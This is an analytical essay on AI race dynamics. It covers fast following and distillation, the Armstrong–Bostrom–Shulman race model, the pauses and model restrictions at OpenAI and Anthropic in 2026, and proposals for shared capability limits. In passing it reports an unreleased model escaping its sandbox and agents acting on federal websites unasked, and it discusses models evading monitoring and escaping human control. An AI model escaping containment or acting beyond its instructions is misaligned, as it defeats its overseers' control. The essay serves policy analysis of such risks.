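Chinese makers of open-weight models depend more on the leaders, but nobody has measured how much. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by twelve months without distillation and by about five with it. If this follower could no longer distill at all, it would need twelve months to cover a gap that now takes it about five, which gives a rough estimate for d of 0.6. This estimate depends on the example's assumptions about growth and distillation, which are guesses.

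Other evidence is mixed. Followers have stayed a roughly constant number of months behind although the leaders' pace on Epoch AI's index more than doubled, so the followers' pace must have more than doubled too. The leaders' advances may have sped them up, or all the firms may have gained from more compute and from reinforcement learning. On the other side, MiniMax and Zhipu spend most of their compute on their own experiments, and DeepSeek already had its reinforcement learning algorithm when OpenAI announced o1. An estimate between 0.25 and 0.6 seems reasonable for these firms.

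The formula also overstates the effect of a pause if the leader stops training but keeps selling its latest model. The follower could learn from that model at full speed until it caught up. After that, it would have to make progress on its own. The full delay applies when the lead consists of models that no outsider has used.

### What the model leaves out

First, this leaves out the fact that there are several leaders, so a follower that can no longer learn from one can learn from another. Suppose Chinese firms owe half of their progress to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in equal parts. If one of the three stops, d is at most one-sixth, and a four-month lead over the Chinese firms lasts less than five months. If all three stop together, it lasts eight months. For a company that stops alone, the rival that matters is the closest one that carries on, which is usually another American firm.

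A company can also keep working on everything that its pause doesn't cover. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn of an overhang, a stock of better training methods that researchers have found but not yet used. Someone could leak or steal these methods, which would speed up other firms. The company could also use them all at once when its pause ended and return close to its old path. It would then have lost less of its lead than the formula implies, but the public would have gained less time. Larsen and colleagues still favor a temporary slowdown, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

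Finally, the model measures progress in months, and a month now brings more progress than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the new pace, a four-month lead amounts to a difference in error of about 0.05, up from 0.007. A follower that hasn't sped up by as much will need more than four months to close that gap.

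### Formal models of an AI race

The best-known formal model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster.

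Suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader chooses safety s. A follower that accepts defeat gets a value of s × (1 − enmity). To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − lead, which is then also the value it can expect. It stays behind as long as s × enmity is no greater than the lead, so the leader can afford:

**Leader's safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)**

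With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead reduces that chance to 50%. This result formalizes the view that a lead gives a company time to work on safety, and it implies that fast following is dangerous because it shortens leads.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity can raise the danger, and that teams take more risks the more they know about capabilities, including their own. The last result is a problem for agreements on limits, because firms can't check each other's compliance without such information.

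The model has no spillovers, so a leader's caution does nothing to slow its rivals. If we add them, so that each unit of the leader's safety also lowers the follower's capability by d units, the leader's safety can be as high as lead / (enmity − d). With the same lead and enmity as before and d at 0.5, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 33%. If d is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

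Later work changes other assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, the outcome depends on how long the race lasts. If the race can be won soon, teams that ignore safety tend to win. In a longer race, accidents have more time to set careless teams back, and under some conditions rules that force caution would make society worse off. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager consider a leader that shares technology with a laggard if the laggard drops out of the race, much as nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that give up nuclear weapons.

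Real companies get their leads by racing, which pushes rivals to race harder. Whether a company should seek a lead so that it can use it for safety therefore depends on how much danger it adds while getting ahead. The model doesn't measure that danger, because it treats the lead as a matter of luck.

### What happened when companies held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but released only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5. Two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own full-sized version in August, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had described the model in a paper, so they only had to rebuild it. Holding back therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months. OpenAI found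 no strong evidence of misuse afterward, so it is impossible to tell from this case whether the delay prevented any harm.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because the model had a specific dangerous skill. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before others exploited them. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute found to be about as good at hacking. OpenAI could hardly have learned this skill from a model it had no access to, so the case supports a d near zero between the leaders. Chinese firms were slower, and in July Kimi K3 was still far behind the American models in hacking tests.

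The restriction gave defenders some weeks of privileged use, although it didn't keep the skill scarce among the top firms. That benefit is the most robust argument for a short delay because it depends only on someone using the time well, not on rivals slowing down.

OpenAI has paused training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources from frontier training to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in late September, after its agents had acted on federal websites in ways nobody had asked for, and promised to resume only with more safeguards. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

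Rivals kept releasing models that autumn, and by late October Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the two highest scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Both models must have begun training before the September pause, so their scores are weak evidence of how rivals respond to a pause. OpenAI returned to second place in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's leaders say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but most of that disadvantage would appear in later models.

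Anthropic followed in November. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic can wait no longer than about two weeks, because its closest rival may be only weeks behind.

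### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety policies already allow for this pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

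Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that once a rival had passed a danger threshold without proper safeguards, lowering its own safeguards would add little to the risk. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards weren't ready. Its decision to delay now depends partly on whether it is ahead of its rivals.

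When rivals catch up quickly, such promises may last only as long as the company's lead. The reasoning behind them also holds better for some dangers than for others. If one public model already gives terrorists useful instructions, a second adds little danger. But a rival's recklessness doesn't justify relaxing precautions against loss of control, because if two models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, the second raises the chance that at least one escapes from 10% to 19%.

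### The November 2026 proposals for common limits

Many AI executives would rather slow down together. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that AI was moving too fast but kept building. The White House science adviser replied that labs that considered their products dangerous were free to stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its head, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. A slowdown could protect the leading company's position, which is a reason for outsiders to set the terms.

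On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

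Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. On a private set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, that drop is like going from 2.7 equally likely choices for each token to 2.1.

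Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks. Loss ignores what a model learns in reinforcement learning:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
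| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make the loss worse without making the model weaker. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks have already contributed to recent incidents (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that they could spend the time finding better ways to train. In addition to loss, Kaplan wants to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research.

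Each company measures loss on its own code, so the published figures aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

A limit that only the leaders accept doesn't slow a follower that is still below it. If Moonshot stayed outside the agreement, it could keep closing the gap while the American firms waited at the limit, and the formula for a pause would apply to the whole group. With a lead of four to six months and d at 0.5, the members would have 8 to 12 months before they had to raise the limit, bring Moonshot in or let it pass them. That estimate is optimistic if they kept selling their best models. Amodei's plan addresses the problem by combining talks with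 China and continued export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese firms whatever the leaders release.

### Four kinds of restraint

Holding back can mean several things, and each closes different routes to followers.

| Restraint | What rivals lose | What rivals keep | Main cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training | Future models to learn from | Everything already on sale or published | Its lead |
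| Not releasing | The new model's answers, and perhaps the news that it exists | Older models and their own research | Sales of its best model |
| Not publishing | The leader's methods | The model's answers and what former employees know | Outside scrutiny and help |
| Not selling widely | Most of the answers they would need for distillation | The news that the capability exists | Some of those sales |

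Fast following is hardest on a company that stops training, because it gives up its own progress while rivals can still learn from its past work. Keeping a finished model internal preserves the lead and slows distillers more than stopping training does, but it doesn't protect the public from accidents inside the company, such as the escape of an unreleased model from OpenAI's sandbox. If the company also uses the model for research, its lead grows and the race may speed up.

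A leader loses few sales by withholding publications. Withholding them probably delays capable rivals by months at most, since DeepSeek published a working method 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Safety methods are different, because a leader should want rivals to copy them. Selling only to vetted customers is useful mainly when defenders need time to prepare, as with Mythos Preview.

### The best case on each side

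The case against a long pause by one company depends on how close the top firms are in capability. If Anthropic had stopped in September 2026 with Fable 5.1, OpenAI would have matched it within eight days. Anthropic would have lost the income that pays for its safety research, and its researchers would have had only older models to study. Amodei considers current models far more useful for alignment research than those of 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense. A company that falls behind may likewise be studying models that no longer show the most important dangers. On present evidence, this argument is convincing against a solo training pause of more than a few weeks.

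Restraint can be worthwhile even if one company can't hold back the whole field. A short delay can give defenders time, and keeping the most dangerous models from customers prevents others from distilling them. Rivals can also imitate restraint. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in September, a White House accord urged similar steps across the industry, and Anthropic postponed its own training within about two months of OpenAI's second pause. Each company that joins makes it easier for the others to wait, because the closest rival still moving is then further behind. If all three American leaders slowed down, that rival might be four to six months behind and partly dependent on them. If Google alone kept going at full speed, the lead over the closest moving rival would shrink to weeks again.
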